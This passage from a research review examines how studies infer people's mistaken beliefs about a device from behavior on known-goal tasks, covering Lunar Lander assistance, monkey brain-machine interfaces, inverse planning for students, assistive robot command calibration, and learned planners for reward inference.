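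This is convenient for anyone building such software, because a new player could get help without calibration. But it is ambiguous evidence about beliefs. The twelve players may well share a mistaken sense of how quickly things fall on a screen. But they also share human reaction times, and the researchers assumed the same reward function for all of them, so an error from either source would push every fit in the same direction. The search over a grid of game speeds would also hide differences smaller than one step.

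A later experiment that Reddy reports did find differences between people, but it assumed a different cause of bad landings. Twelve participants had to keep the lander level with the side thrusters. Reddy assumed that they misjudged the lander's current tilt, whereas the earlier study looked for errors in what players expected their actions to do. The software fitted a curve relating the tilt on the screen to the tilt each player seemed to perceive, then exaggerated the tilt indicator to compensate. The lander's average tilt fell (F(1,11) = 6.30, p < 0.05), and the fitted curves varied from player to player.

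All twelve played without help first, so practice could have contributed to their improvement, although Reddy found that performance was fairly level until the help began and then improved sharply. Reddy also acknowledges that the better flying may not have come from more accurate beliefs, because the experiment did not measure beliefs directly. The fitted values in the earlier study may not reflect players' beliefs either. People may both misread the tilt and expect a slower game, but each fit allowed for only one of these errors. A player who made the other error would still have received a fitted value for the one the fit allowed.

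### No new goals and no inferred rewards

The players aimed for the same nine landing sites with and without help, so the study did not test whether a model fitted on some goals still describes a player pursuing another. Carrying a model over to new goals is the main reason to fit a belief. The nine goals are also very similar, since each ends in a gentle landing on level legs and only the place changes. A habit of braking late would look the same at all nine sites, whether it came from a belief about physics or from something else.

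A NIPS reviewer suggested adding a lander experiment with a slightly different objective, such as hovering. This would have been a good choice because the competing explanations predict different mistakes. A player who underestimates gravity should tend to use too little thrust and settle below the intended height. One who knows the physics but reacts late should drift past that height in both directions. The experiment could then test whether a model fitted to landings predicts which mistake a player makes.

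The same reviewer noticed that the paper's opening is largely about inferring rewards, while its experiment with people is about assistance. Reddy and colleagues inferred rewards only from simulated users, but their human data would have allowed a modest test of reward inference. They could have fitted the model on eight landing sites, hidden the location of the ninth, and checked whether they could identify the player's target better with the fitted physics than with the real physics.

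Reward inference would be a harder test to pass than assistance. Software that slows the craft can help a player even if it models the cause of their crashes incorrectly. But if a player drifts past the flags because they react slowly, and the fitted physics does not predict the drift, an observer inferring the player's goal will place the target too far along.

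## Evidence from monkeys and students given known goals

Years before the Lunar Lander study, two groups of researchers had used tasks with known goals to work out what someone believed about their actions. Each had evidence that Reddy and colleagues lacked. One group recorded the brain activity that drove every movement, and the other asked participants what they believed.

### Two monkeys and a cursor

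*Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015) studied two rhesus monkeys that steered a cursor through a brain-machine interface, a device that turns neural activity into movement. Each trial began with the cursor in the middle of the screen. One of 16 targets evenly spaced around a circle then appeared, and the monkey had two seconds to move the cursor to it. Holding the cursor there briefly earned the monkey water. Both monkeys succeeded on nearly every trial, in under a second on average, so they were almost certainly trying to reach the target.

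A cursor is easier to study than an arm. Nobody knows exactly how an arm responds to a given pattern of neural activity, and a monkey feels its arm as well as seeing it. The monkeys could only see the cursor, and the researchers had written the rule that moved it, which they call the mapping:

v = Bu + b

Here v is the cursor's velocity, and u lists how often each recorded neural unit fired over the last 167 milliseconds. A unit is one neuron, or a few whose signals the electrodes could not separate. There were about 26 units in monkey A and 39 in monkey C. The matrix B gives the direction and strength with which each unit's firing moves the cursor, and b cancels the movement that the units' usual firing would cause. The researchers set B at the start of each day, using 40 to 50 practice trials.

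Even skilled monkeys sometimes sent the cursor on a roundabout path. The researchers measured these errors as the angle by which the cursor would have missed the target if it had kept going in the same direction. When the cursor and target each have a radius of 7 millimetres and are 85 millimetres apart, any direction within about 9.5 degrees of the target's center would hit it, so the error is zero. A direction 30 degrees off center has an error of 20.5 degrees.

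These errors could come from random noise in the neurons or from a false belief about which way each unit pushes the cursor. A monkey presumably doesn't think about individual neurons, so "false belief" here means only that it produces activity that would be right if the units pushed the cursor in different directions.

### Reconstructing what the monkey expected

Monkeys see the cursor with a delay. After a target appeared, monkey A's neural activity took 100 milliseconds to reflect it, and monkey C's took 133. Yet the monkeys' commands pointed closest to the target when measured from the cursor's current position, which suggests that they were predicting where the cursor was. If they had steered by what they last saw, their commands would have pointed closest when measured from the cursor's position 100 or 133 milliseconds earlier.

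Golub and colleagues reconstruct this prediction with a method they call internal model estimation. The calculation starts from the last position and velocity that the monkey could have seen, then moves forward to the present in steps of 33 milliseconds:

p̃ₖ = p̃ₖ₋₁ + Δṽₖ₋₁

ṽₖ = Ãṽₖ₋₁ + B̃uₖ + b̃

A tilde marks what the monkey expects rather than what happens. The expected position p̃ changes by the expected velocity ṽ times the length of a step, Δ. The expected velocity depends on the latest neural activity and on the previous velocity, and Ã determines how much of the previous velocity carries over. The monkey acts as if the units had the pushes in B̃. The full model also includes a random term for expectations not captured by these equations.

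Suppose the cursor was level with the target when the monkey last saw it. The commands since then have carried it 6 millimetres too high, but under the monkey's model they carried it straight ahead, so the monkey will aim straight ahead again from where it believes the cursor is. On the screen, the monkey will seem to have ignored the error.

The last equation connects these expectations to the known goal:

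G = p̃ₜ + αₜṽₜ

G is the target's position, and αₜ is a number, zero or greater, that the fitting procedure chooses separately for each step. The monkey is assumed to expect its command to move the cursor straight toward the target from where it thinks the cursor is. Another random term allows for imperfect aim. Because αₜ can be any size, the equation restricts the direction of the intended movement but not its speed. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the expected positions under the current model and adjusting the model to fit those positions.

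Because the researchers left speed free, they did not need an assumption like the one in the Lunar Lander study about how much a player minds coming in fast. They needed to know only the target's position, but in place of a planner they had to assume that subjects aimed straight at the target. That assumption is reasonable on an empty screen, where the cursor did go roughly straight on average. It would not work for the lander, because a good pilot has to slow down and level the craft before touching down.

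They also assumed that the monkey's model has the same linear form as the real mapping, so that the possible models include the correct one. But a person's model of a linear device may not be linear. *The dynamics of motor learning through the formation of internal models* makes this point about people who steer a cursor with body movements. When several movements produce the same result, a person may choose among them by a nonlinear rule.

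Golub, Chase and Yu published an earlier version of the method in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (2013). They applied it to one monkey and estimated the visual delay together with the internal model, whereas the later study measured the delay separately. They also found that the fitted model explained the neural signals significantly better than the real dynamics did.

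### How much of the error the models explained

Golub and colleagues fitted each model to most of a session's trials and tested it on the rest. For each test trial, they predicted the intended movement from the neural activity and the last position and velocity the monkey could have seen, without using the target. The average error was 70 per cent smaller under the fitted model than on the screen for monkey A, and 59 per cent smaller for monkey C. They summarize this reduction as about 65 per cent of the error. Even when the cursor took a roundabout path, most commands would have sent it towards the target if the fitted model had been true.

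Testing on separate trials also answers the objection that the result is circular. The fitting procedure selects a model under which commands point at targets, so we would expect them to do so on the trials used for fitting, but fitting does not guarantee this on new trials. Overfitting is also unlikely, because monkey A's model has about 58 parameters, not counting the noise terms and the values of α, and a typical session provided about 3,500 steps.

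Most of the improvement came from the fitted pushes. The researchers set Ã to zero, so that the intended velocity depended only on current neural activity. This version still removed 54 per cent of the error for monkey A and 46 per cent for monkey C, measured against cursor commands without smoothing over time.

The details of how the monkey predicts the cursor's position mattered much less. A model in which the monkey aims from where it last saw the cursor, and several others, had similar errors on new trials. The 65 per cent is therefore good evidence that the monkeys acted as if the pushes were different from the real ones, but weak evidence about how they made up for the delay. The evidence for prediction comes mainly from the separate test of where the commands pointed best.

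The result also depended on having neural recordings. When Golub and colleagues fitted the model to the cursor's velocity instead of the neural activity, the errors under the fitted model were about as large as the real ones, or larger. To see why, suppose two units move a cursor left or right, and u₁ and u₂ are their firing rates above or below normal. The cursor's real velocity, with positive numbers meaning rightward, is u₁ + u₂, but the monkey acts as if it were 2u₁.

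| u₁ | u₂ | Real velocity | Velocity the monkey expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | −2 |

In the last row, the cursor goes right although the monkey meant it to go left. An observer who sees only the cursor records a velocity of 2 every time, so they cannot recover the three different intentions. When the cursor moves in two dimensions, a model fitted to velocities can do little more than rotate and rescale every movement in the same way.

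The researchers confirmed this by shuffling the neural activity between moments without changing any cursor movement. The method again failed to explain the errors. This is a useful check because a method that could find a false belief in any data would have found one here.

The failure with velocities is a serious warning about fitting beliefs to behavior alone, especially in tasks where the record leaves out the person's commands. The cursor's velocity is only the effect of a command. The lander's log contains both the key the player pressed and what the craft then did, so a player who confuses two keys leaves evidence of it. An observer who sees a car skid but not what the driver did with the pedals and the wheel has evidence more like the cursor velocities.

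Key presses still provide much less data than neural activity. The lander player chooses among six commands, while monkey A's activity consisted of 26 firing rates at each step. Key presses may be enough to estimate one number, such as game speed, but are unlikely to be enough to estimate a belief as detailed as the monkeys' model.

### Other explanations for the mismatch

The reviewers of Golub and colleagues' paper were not sure that the fitted model represented a belief. One reviewer suggested that the monkey might know the mapping perfectly well but have noisy neurons. If the noise makes certain units rise and fall together, fitting can give those units pushes that cancel it out. The fitted model would then appear to match the monkey's intentions better than the real mapping does, even though the monkey was not mistaken about the mapping.

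The researchers tested whether correlated noise could explain this result by simulating a monkey with correct beliefs. For each of 32 directions, they averaged the recorded activity that had moved the cursor that way, and treated the average as the activity such a monkey would intend. They then added noise taken from the recordings. The simulated activity had larger errors under the fitted model than under the real mapping, the opposite of what they found with the real activity. Noise also increased the errors by about the same amount under both, so the fitted model was not cancelling it especially well. Both results make correlated noise a poor explanation.

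A reviewer also asked whether the monkeys might be unable to produce the activity that the mapping required. Earlier research had found that monkeys control a cursor much more easily with some patterns of activity than with others. Golub and colleagues replied that the recorded activity covered the full range of cursor directions, with gaps typically smaller than a quarter of a degree. This rules out the possibility that the monkeys could only move the cursor up, down, left and right. It is weaker evidence that they could produce every pattern on demand, because a monkey that produces a pattern at some point in a session may still struggle to produce it when needed.

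The hardest objection to answer is that the researchers may have tuned the device badly. A reviewer asked why they shouldn't have used the fitted model as the mapping from the start. The researchers agreed that using it might improve control of the cursor and left this to future experiments. A mismatch between the fitted model and the real mapping could mean that the monkey is wrong about the device or that the device is badly tuned to the monkey. The fitted push was close to the real one for some units and very different for others, with no consistent pattern. We would expect this scatter if 40 or 50 practice trials had given imprecise estimates of the pushes.

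The distinction hardly matters for building a better device, because in either case the engineer should make the cursor go where the monkey intends. The results on speed suggest that the fitted model captures the monkey's intentions. While the monkey waited for a target and had to keep the cursor still, the model implied an intended speed lower than the cursor's real speed. During movements, it implied a higher one. Both results fit an animal that wants to hold still and then get its water quickly. The researchers had assumed nothing about speed, and they fitted the model only to the part of each trial between the start of movement and arrival at the target, so the fit used no data from the waiting period.

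### When the mapping changed

If the fitted model only described a fixed habit of the motor cortex, it should stay the same when the device changes. Golub and colleagues tested this in 36 sessions with monkey A. After an average of 169 successful trials with the familiar mapping, they rotated some of the pushes. In 20 of the sessions, for example, they rotated half of the units' pushes by 60 degrees. The effect was similar to rotating all of the cursor's movements. The monkey then completed several hundred trials with the altered mapping. In most sessions, the researchers then restored the original mapping.

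To follow the monkey's beliefs, they fitted a new model every 16 trials to the latest 48 trials, three per target. The fitted model gradually moved towards the altered mapping and later back towards the original, but some mismatch remained at the end of each phase.

Before the change, the fitted model was stable. A model fitted to the last 48 familiar trials explained the earlier ones as well as the moving estimate did, and the monkey's performance did not improve. The monkey kept a false belief that caused most of its errors. The researchers suggest that these errors were too rare to force a correction, since the monkey was already getting its water on nearly every trial. If they are right, a practiced user can keep a false belief for as long as it works well enough, which would give Reddy and colleagues the stability they need. However, a model fitted before the change would soon have been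 out of date after it, which limits how long a fitted model can be reused.

The adaptation shows that the fitted model captured something the monkey had learned about using the device, but not that the monkey's brain contains anything like the fitted equations. Any learning that brought the cursor back on course would have changed the neural activity and therefore the fitted model. The researchers describe the model as a statistical account of the monkey's prior beliefs and make no claim about which brain circuits produce them.

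### Weighing a list of misconceptions

Teachers often work out what a student has misunderstood by watching how the student tackles a problem. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, turned this into a calculation. The student has a known goal, such as winning a level of a game, but may be wrong about what their actions do. The researchers list the possible beliefs, each of them an internal dynamics model T, and calculate how probable each one is given what the student did:

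p(T | a, s) ∝ p(T) Πᵢ p(aᵢ | sᵢ, T, R)

Here a is the student's actions, s is the states in which the student took them, and R is the known reward function. The prior, p(T), is an estimate of how common each misconception is, made before anyone has watched this student. The product multiplies the probabilities of each action for a student who wants R and believes T. The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

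Suppose a student who has to fly a spaceship to the left would press button A with probability 0.7 if they think it moves the ship left, 0.1 if they think it moves the ship up, and 0.2 if they think it moves the ship at random. If the three beliefs were equally common to begin with, their probabilities after the student presses A are 70, 10 and 20 per cent. If the ship is still too far to the right and the student presses A again, the probabilities become about 91, 2 and 7 per cent.

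In Rafferty and colleagues' model, the student chooses actions by nearly the same rule as in Reddy and colleagues' method, but values a future choice at the average value of the available actions, weighted by how likely the student is to take each one. This average leaves out the extra amount that the soft value adds. For two actions worth 2 and 1 with β = 1, the average is about 1.73, compared with a soft value of 2.31.

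With a list of candidate beliefs, the observer can solve the planning problem exactly for each one and does not need a penalty on Bellman errors. The resulting probabilities also show how sure the observer should be of each belief, whereas inverse soft Q-learning returns a single best model. But this method cannot identify a misconception that is not on the list. If all the candidates are wrong, it still divides all the probability among them.

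### Spaceships, microbes and algebra

To check whether the inferred beliefs were right, Rafferty and colleagues had 25 people learn to steer a spaceship with unfamiliar buttons. They told participants that each button either usually moved the ship in one particular direction or moved it at random. Participants alternated between trying the buttons and planning flights. For each plan, they entered a series of button presses meant to take the ship to a given place. They could also use a menu below each button to state what they thought it did.

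The most probable belief under the model matched the participant's stated beliefs about the buttons they used in 73 per cent of flight plans, or about 110 of 150, with six plans per person. Some of the mismatches may have been unavoidable because the evidence was ambiguous. If the ship has to go two squares left and two up, someone who presses A twice and then B twice might believe that A means left and B means up, or the other way round. In such cases, the model tended to give similar probabilities to all the beliefs that fitted.

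*Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), a longer article on the same approach, reports that the model was about as accurate as human observers in two laboratory experiments. This suggests that many of the model's mistakes occur because the actions give too little information.

Rafferty and colleagues also analyzed an educational game in which students play a microbe and buy parts for their cell. Mitochondria and chloroplasts both help the microbe survive, but buying too many wastes resources. The researchers looked at data from 127 students in seven schools on the level that introduces sunlight. They used each student's purchases and attempts to infer how many of each part the student thought was best.

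Nobody had asked these students what they believed, so the researchers compared the inferred beliefs with scores on a later test of the material. The inferred beliefs for both mitochondria (F = 4.9, p < 0.001) and chloroplasts (F = 2.9, p < 0.01) significantly predicted a student's estimated ability. Students with moderate inferred beliefs did best, as would be expected if they had understood the game.

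This evidence is weaker than that from the spaceship experiment. A student who is good at biology will probably buy sensible amounts and also do well on the test, so the raw number of purchases might have predicted the scores just as well. Students could also replay a level after failing, and may have changed their minds between attempts.

Later work applied the approach to algebra, where the goal is to solve an equation and the student may have false beliefs about which steps are allowed. *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning* (Rafferty and Griffiths, 2014) analyzes the steps a student writes down without restricting how the student gets from one to the next. Many tutoring programs make diagnosis easier by requiring a fixed order of steps or correcting each step before the student can continue. Rafferty and Griffiths (2015) argue that this can frustrate students and slow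 their practice.

The algebra model in *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, by Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, also distinguishes wrong rules from arithmetic slips. A student who turns 3(2 + 5x) into 6 + 5x seems to believe that the 3 multiplies only the first term. A student who turns 1 + 5.9x + 3.2x into 1 + 8.1x knows what to do but has added wrongly. The lander study had no comparable way to explain an error without a false belief.

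Rafferty built an online tutor on this basis, which let students practice solving equations and then diagnosed their understanding. Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, describes preliminary experiments in which the model fitted most participants' behavior well and its diagnoses agreed with a more conventional assessment. In separate laboratory experiments, feedback based on inferred beliefs helped people learn more efficiently. Rafferty also studied how to choose games that reveal more about a player's beliefs.

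### What each study could check

All three experiments used a known goal to infer beliefs, but they differed in their assumptions and their methods for checking the result.

| | Monkeys | Spaceship | Microbe game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known goal | Reach the target | Reach a given place | Survive the level |
| Assumed behavior | Aiming straight from the expected position | Good planning with some noise | Good planning with some noise |
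| Possible beliefs | Any linear mapping | Each button moves one way or at random | Best numbers of two cell parts |
| Separate evidence | Speed, and response to a changed mapping | Stated beliefs | Test scores |

Asking people what they believe is the most direct check, and it works well for buttons because "A moves left" is easy to put into words. It would work less well for the lander, because players might describe gravity correctly and still brake too late. For beliefs that show only in what people do, a better test is to change the device and see whether the fitted model changes too. Reddy and colleagues could have changed the game speed partway through and fitted the model again. A player who had learned a false belief about the speed should gradually have revised it, while one who just reacted late would probably have continued to do so.

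The monkey study also comes closest to testing whether a fitted belief helps an observer recognize a goal. On the test trials, the researchers did not give the model the target's location, yet the intended movements it inferred pointed much closer to the target than the cursor's real movements did. An observer guessing the target from a few moments of neural activity would therefore have done better with the fitted model than with the real mapping. But the test trials used the same 16 targets as the fitting, so the observer would only have had to recognize a familiar goal.

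## A narrower approach: calibrating only what a person means by each command

Golub and colleagues traced most of the error they explained in their monkeys to one part of the fitted model, the direction in which the monkey acted as if each unit pushed the cursor. Some researchers who build assistive robots estimate only the corresponding part of a person's beliefs, which is the motion the person intends by each push of a joystick or puff of breath. They leave out what the person expects to happen afterwards.

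This approach has largely practical advantages. Someone who steers a robot arm from a wheelchair may tire quickly, so a few minutes of calibration are much better than an afternoon. There is also less to estimate. On the grid with four commands, a table of what each command means has only 16 entries if the meanings are the same on every square, while a full model of the person's beliefs has thousands. Because researchers can ask about a command directly, they don't need a reward function or an assumption about how well the person plans.

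### Showing a motion and asking for the command

Li, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control*, used a two-axis joystick to control a robot arm with seven joints. A program called a decoder turned each joystick position into speeds for all seven joints. The decoder learned this from demonstrations of related tasks, and nobody chose what its two inputs should mean, so pushing the stick left might lift the robot's hand or swing it forward.

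Li and colleagues put a small neural network in front of the unchanged decoder to translate the person's joystick input into the input the decoder needs. To train this network, they had the robot make a movement and then asked the person which joystick input they would use to produce it. The movements came from random inputs to the decoder, so the method never had to infer what the person wanted. Each question is in effect a one-step calibration task whose known goal is the state the robot has just reached.

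The robot's state is s before the movement and s* afterwards, and the person's answer is h. Training adjusts the network f so that the decoder, given f(h, s), moves the arm from s to a state as close as possible to s*. The network needs s as an input because the same command can mean different things at different times. Pushing forward may mean "go towards the cup" while the hand is empty and "tip the cup" once the robot is holding it.

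Nobody will answer hundreds of these questions, so the researchers also build in what they think people expect of any control, which lets them learn about many other pushes from a single answer. Suppose the robot's hand moves 4 centimetres to the left and the person answers with half a push to the left. If people expect movement in proportion to their push, a quarter push should move the hand 2 centimetres and a full push 8. If they expect an opposite push to undo a movement, half a push to the right should bring the hand back. If they expect a push to do much the same thing from nearby positions, half a push to the left should also move the hand about 4 centimetres when it starts slightly higher up.

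These expectations, which the researchers call proportionality, reversibility and consistency, enter the training as penalties:

L = L_answers + λ₁L_prop + λ₂L_rev + λ₃L_con

L_answers is the average error on the person's answers. The other terms are penalties that measure how far the mapping departs from each expectation, and the λs set their weights. The penalties require no input from the person, so the software can apply them to movements the robot has recorded by itself.

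In simulation, a virtual user answered 10 questions for the simpler tasks and 20 for reaching a bottle and pouring from it. Networks trained with at least one of the penalties did twice as well as a network trained on the answers alone. With all three penalties, the network almost matched one trained on plenty of answers, and it kept its lead when the virtual user answered carelessly. But the virtual user's preferences, such as one joystick axis for each direction of movement, fit the assumptions well, so the simulation shows how much the assumptions help when they are true.

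Ten volunteers then tried the real arm. They answered 7 questions before steering it around an obstacle, 10 before pouring from a cup into two bowls, and 30 before fetching a cup, carrying it to a bowl and pouring. Each person used the raw decoder, a network trained only on their answers, and a network trained on their answers with the penalties added, in a balanced order. On every task, people using the network with the penalties finished fastest, moved the hand along the shortest path and spent the smallest share of their time undoing their own movements. In a survey, they rated it significantly higher than both alternatives throughout. With the network trained only on answers, some participants got stuck because no push of the stick moved the arm in the direction they wanted.

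The raw decoder is a weak baseline, however, because its mapping was arbitrary and almost any sensible mapping should have beaten it. In the simulation, Li and colleagues also tried a single simple correction for all positions of the arm, which did worse than the learned mappings, but they did not test it with the volunteers. Their study therefore does not show whether people differ enough to need individual mappings. Rajapakshe, Odobez and Senft (2025), in *Giving Sense to Inputs*, designed one mapping for everybody, which ties joystick movements to directions along the robot's planned path. In a study with 20 participants, it reduced workload and improved usability compared with a baseline mapping. Li and colleagues could have tested the value of personal calibration by giving some volunteers a mapping learned from someone else.

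They also ask people what they would like a command to do, which may differ from what those people believe it does. Someone may know that pushing left lifts the arm and wish that it didn't. The preference is more useful for building a controller, but inferring goals from old recordings requires knowing what the person believed at the time.

### Wrong mappings and slips

A person can also know the right command and fail to produce it. This happens often with a sip-and-puff, a straw that people with severe paralysis use to steer a wheelchair by breathing. Because the device distinguishes only hard and soft sips and hard and soft puffs, the user can move in only one dimension at a time and has to switch modes to move in another. Someone who blows a little too hard may switch modes when they meant to move.

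Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, treat a wrong idea of the mapping and a slip of the breath as separate causes of the same bad command:

p(a | m) ∝ p(a) Σᵢ p(m | i) p(i | a)

Here a is what the person wants the robot to do, i is the breath they intend, and m is the breath the device registers. The term p(i | a) describes the person's idea of the mapping, p(m | i) describes their slips, and p(a) is how likely they are to want each action at this point in the task.

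Ordinary driving reveals only m, so the researchers used a separate instructed task for each cause. To measure participants' idea of the mapping, they showed them a picture of a robot action and asked them to select the breath that produces it. To measure slips, they displayed the name of a breath, such as "Soft Puff", and asked participants to produce it. Participants can follow that instruction without knowing what a soft puff does, so a wrong breath in this task is a slip. They had five seconds for each attempt.

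Suppose a soft puff moves the robot forward and a hard puff switches the mode. When a user wants to go forward, they think of a soft puff 90 per cent of the time and a hard puff otherwise. Their intended soft puffs come out hard 20 per cent of the time, and their intended hard puffs come out hard 90 per cent of the time. So when they want to go forward, they give a hard puff with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27, and two thirds of that comes from intended soft puffs that come out hard. If they are equally good at remembering the command for switching modes, they give a hard puff with probability 0.83 when they want to switch.

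Now the device registers a hard puff. If both wishes were equally likely beforehand, there is a 25 per cent chance that the user wanted to go forward. If the route runs straight ahead and the software assigns a 90 per cent chance to going forward beforehand, the chance after the puff is about 75 per cent. The software can therefore interpret the same puff in opposite ways, depending on what it assumes about the route.

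Gopinath and colleagues contrast their model with the methods of Reddy and colleagues and of Rafferty and colleagues, which they describe as blaming every poor command on mistaken dynamics. That is a little unfair, because both methods allow for noisy choices. But under the soft choice rule, more serious mistakes are less likely, whereas a person may give a hard puff instead of a soft one because the two breaths are physically alike, however serious the consequences. A method that doesn't model such slips would tend to explain frequent, serious ones as false beliefs. The distinction also matters for the remedy, since more training can correct a wrong idea of the mapping but may do little for someone who has trouble controlling their breath.

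Ten people tested the assistance by steering a simulated robot along set paths, in 360 trials of up to 50 seconds. When the software inferred with high confidence that a breath was unintended, it either blocked the command or replaced it with its best estimate of what the person meant. Replacing commands shortened the trials, raised the success rate and reduced the workload that participants reported. Blocking them made trials longer than they were without assistance. A participant whose command was blocked had to stop and work out the right one, whereas an unaided participant could reach the same mode by switching twice in the other direction.

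Every path required five mode switches. In successful trials, participants made exactly five with either kind of help and up to three times as many without it. This result suggests that much of the benefit came from giving the software the route. Gopinath and colleagues did not compare their system with one that had the route but assumed the same slips for everyone, so it is unclear how much personal calibration contributed. Their participants also repeated the training on the mapping until they reached a minimum standard, which left few wrong mappings to correct. In simulations where the user often had the mapping wrong, help made less difference.

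An earlier pilot by the same researchers gives better support for concentrating on the mapping. They compared a sip-and-puff with a joystick and a head array, a set of controls operated with the head. When they limited the joystick and head array to the same few commands as the sip-and-puff, people did worse with those two devices than before and used all three in similar ways. Much of the difficulty of a sip-and-puff therefore seems to come from its mapping, not from the breathing.

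### Recent studies with instructed commands

Researchers who decode movements from the brain or muscles calibrate in much the same way. In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, a computer first moves a cursor to targets and back while participants try to move a thumb or finger as though steering it with a game controller. As in the study by Li and colleagues, the person sees the motion and supplies the command. *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots* (2026) adds weakness as another possible reason for a failed movement. Its calibration consists of muscle recordings at rest and at full effort, followed by three comfortable reaches to a known target. From these it estimates the person's normal path and how much force they can produce.

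Instructions alone do not ensure that a decoder learns what the person means. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, decoded attempted movements from electrodes on the scalp, which also pick up eye movements. If "Left Leg" had always been paired with a target on the left, the decoder could have learned to detect where people were looking. The researchers therefore showed each instruction at any of eight places on the screen, regardless of which movement it named. The cursor moved towards the instruction whenever the decoder recognized the right movement. When the researchers checked the decoder's trained network, they found no reliable trace of where the instruction had been.

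Three healthy people and one with paralysed legs then used the decoder to make a robot arm pick up a block and put it on a target. They succeeded in 25 of 112 trials with the decoder alone, and in 73 of 112 when a second program located the blocks and targets with a camera and helped with grasping and placing. The paralysed participant went from 0 successes in 32 trials to 10. In a longer task with four blocks, where participants could correct a misplaced block, the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that this participant had a success rate of 93 per cent with the second program's help and failed without it. The gains came from the added program, so they are not evidence for the calibration. Two other paralysed people could not take part because their signals for the chosen leg movements were not clear enough.

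*Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (Hariri, Englehart and Scheme, 2026) tested calibration directly, with less encouraging results. Sixteen people steered a cursor with four hand gestures, which software recognized from muscle activity in the forearm. Three of the controllers learned from up to five instructed repetitions of each gesture by the same person. Six others learned only from recordings of 306 other people. Participants tried to reach 36 targets with each controller, in random order and without knowing which one they were using.

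The best calibrated controller recognized 90.6 per cent of instructed gestures, compared with 73.1 per cent for the best uncalibrated one. But participants reached between 67 and 68 per cent of the targets with the calibrated controllers and between 65 and 73 per cent with the uncalibrated ones. The cursor also took a more direct path with every uncalibrated controller than with any calibrated one. It moved somewhat faster with the calibrated controllers, but adjusting for speed left the difference in directness almost unchanged. People may gesture differently when following an instruction, with no cursor to watch, than when correcting a cursor's course.

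The study leaves open whether calibration helps the people who most need assistance. All 16 participants were able-bodied, and someone with weak or partly paralysed muscles may have little in common with the 306 people in the recordings. Participants had already practiced with an uncalibrated controller, and success rates varied so much between people that the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Each gesture stood for the same direction for everyone, so Hariri and colleagues tested whether software needs to learn what a person's signals look like, not whether it needs to learn what the person thinks a command does. Their result is still a good reason to judge any calibration by how well people steer afterwards, as Li and colleagues did, rather than by how well the software predicts their answers.

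### What happens after the command

A robot arm suits this approach because it can stop as soon as the person lets go of the stick. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, each joint's next position was its current position plus its commanded speed times the length of the time step, so no movement carried over from one step to the next. Where movement does carry over, someone can know what every command means and still be badly wrong about the result.

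The simulated user who moved a small mass with arrow keys expected it to stop by itself. This user would correctly say which key makes a resting mass start moving in each of the four directions, so calibration would reveal no error. But after ten presses of the right key, stopping the mass takes ten presses of the left key, during which the mass travels another 55 per cent of the square's width. No translation of a single key press can produce the immediate stop that the user expected, and the action intent prior fails here for the same reason.

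Questions about a mass that is already moving might expose the mistake. When shown the mass drifting right and slowing down, the user should answer "left", but this user might not. Even then, a command mapping could record the wrong answer only as a different meaning for a key at that speed, not as a belief about inertia that applies at every speed.

Delays are even harder to detect by this method. If a robot responds half a second late, a person who watches only the finished movement doesn't see the delay, so they still name the right command. Later, when they are steering and nothing seems to happen, they push again and overshoot. Similarly, someone pouring water can tilt the cup as they intended but overfill the bowl because they misjudged how fast the water would come out. The Lunar Lander players presumably knew which key fired the main engine, but they fired it too late, and asking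 them what each key does would not have revealed that problem.

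## Rival views: learn the whole planner, or use no known goals

Fitting a dynamics model and fitting a command mapping both require the observer to decide beforehand what kind of mistake a person makes. Some researchers try to avoid this decision by learning everything about how a person turns goals into actions, mistakes included. Others look specifically for mistaken beliefs but try to find them without tasks whose goals are known.

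### Training a network to plan like the person

Shah and colleagues use a neural network as the planner. It takes a map of the world and a reward function, and returns a policy. On each calibration task the observer knows the map wᵢ, the reward function rᵢ and the person's policy πᵢ. Training looks for the network weights θ that bring the network's policies closest to the person's:

minimize Σᵢ L(f_θ(wᵢ, rᵢ), πᵢ) over θ

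Here f_θ is the network, and L is small when the network gives a high probability to the actions the person takes. The observer then freezes the weights. For each task with an unknown reward, the observer guesses a reward function and adjusts it until the frozen network returns the policy the person followed. Shah and colleagues call this procedure Algorithm 1.

The learned planner is a value iteration network, which imitates a standard way of computing a plan. In each round, it calculates the value of every move on every square from the rewards and values of nearby squares, then keeps the value of the best move. The weights in this calculation take the place of transition probabilities, so the network can imitate a person who is wrong about where their moves lead. It can also imitate someone who ignores distant rewards, and the observer doesn't have to specify which kind of person it is.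 But the trained weights need not match anything the person believes, so they don't show the observer which kind it is, and shared autonomy software could not use them to tell where the person expected to go.

Shah and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on simulated people in random 14-by-14 grids. Seven squares in each grid carried a reward or a penalty, and each move had some chance of sending the person sideways. One simulated person planned perfectly. Two gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Of these, one would stop at a small reward on the way to a large one, while the other foresaw this temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. A fourth could not see distant rewards.

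The remaining two had false beliefs about the dynamics. The overconfident one overestimated the chance that its moves would go as planned, and walked close to penalties. The underconfident one overestimated its chance of slipping, and made wide detours. Each of the six also had a noisy version that followed the soft choice rule.

Algorithm 1 learned from 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more. The researchers computed the best plan for each inferred reward function and measured how much true reward it collected, as a percentage of the maximum possible. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate a perfect planner or a noisy one, and inferred rewards as though every person planned that way. They also trained the planner and the rewards jointly, without known rewards.

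| Simulated person | Known rewards (Algorithm 1) | Joint training | Assuming noisy choices | Assuming perfect choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 89.5 | 86.4 | 79.7 | 67.0 |
| Overconfident | 82.1 | 86.7 | 70.7 | 87.5 |
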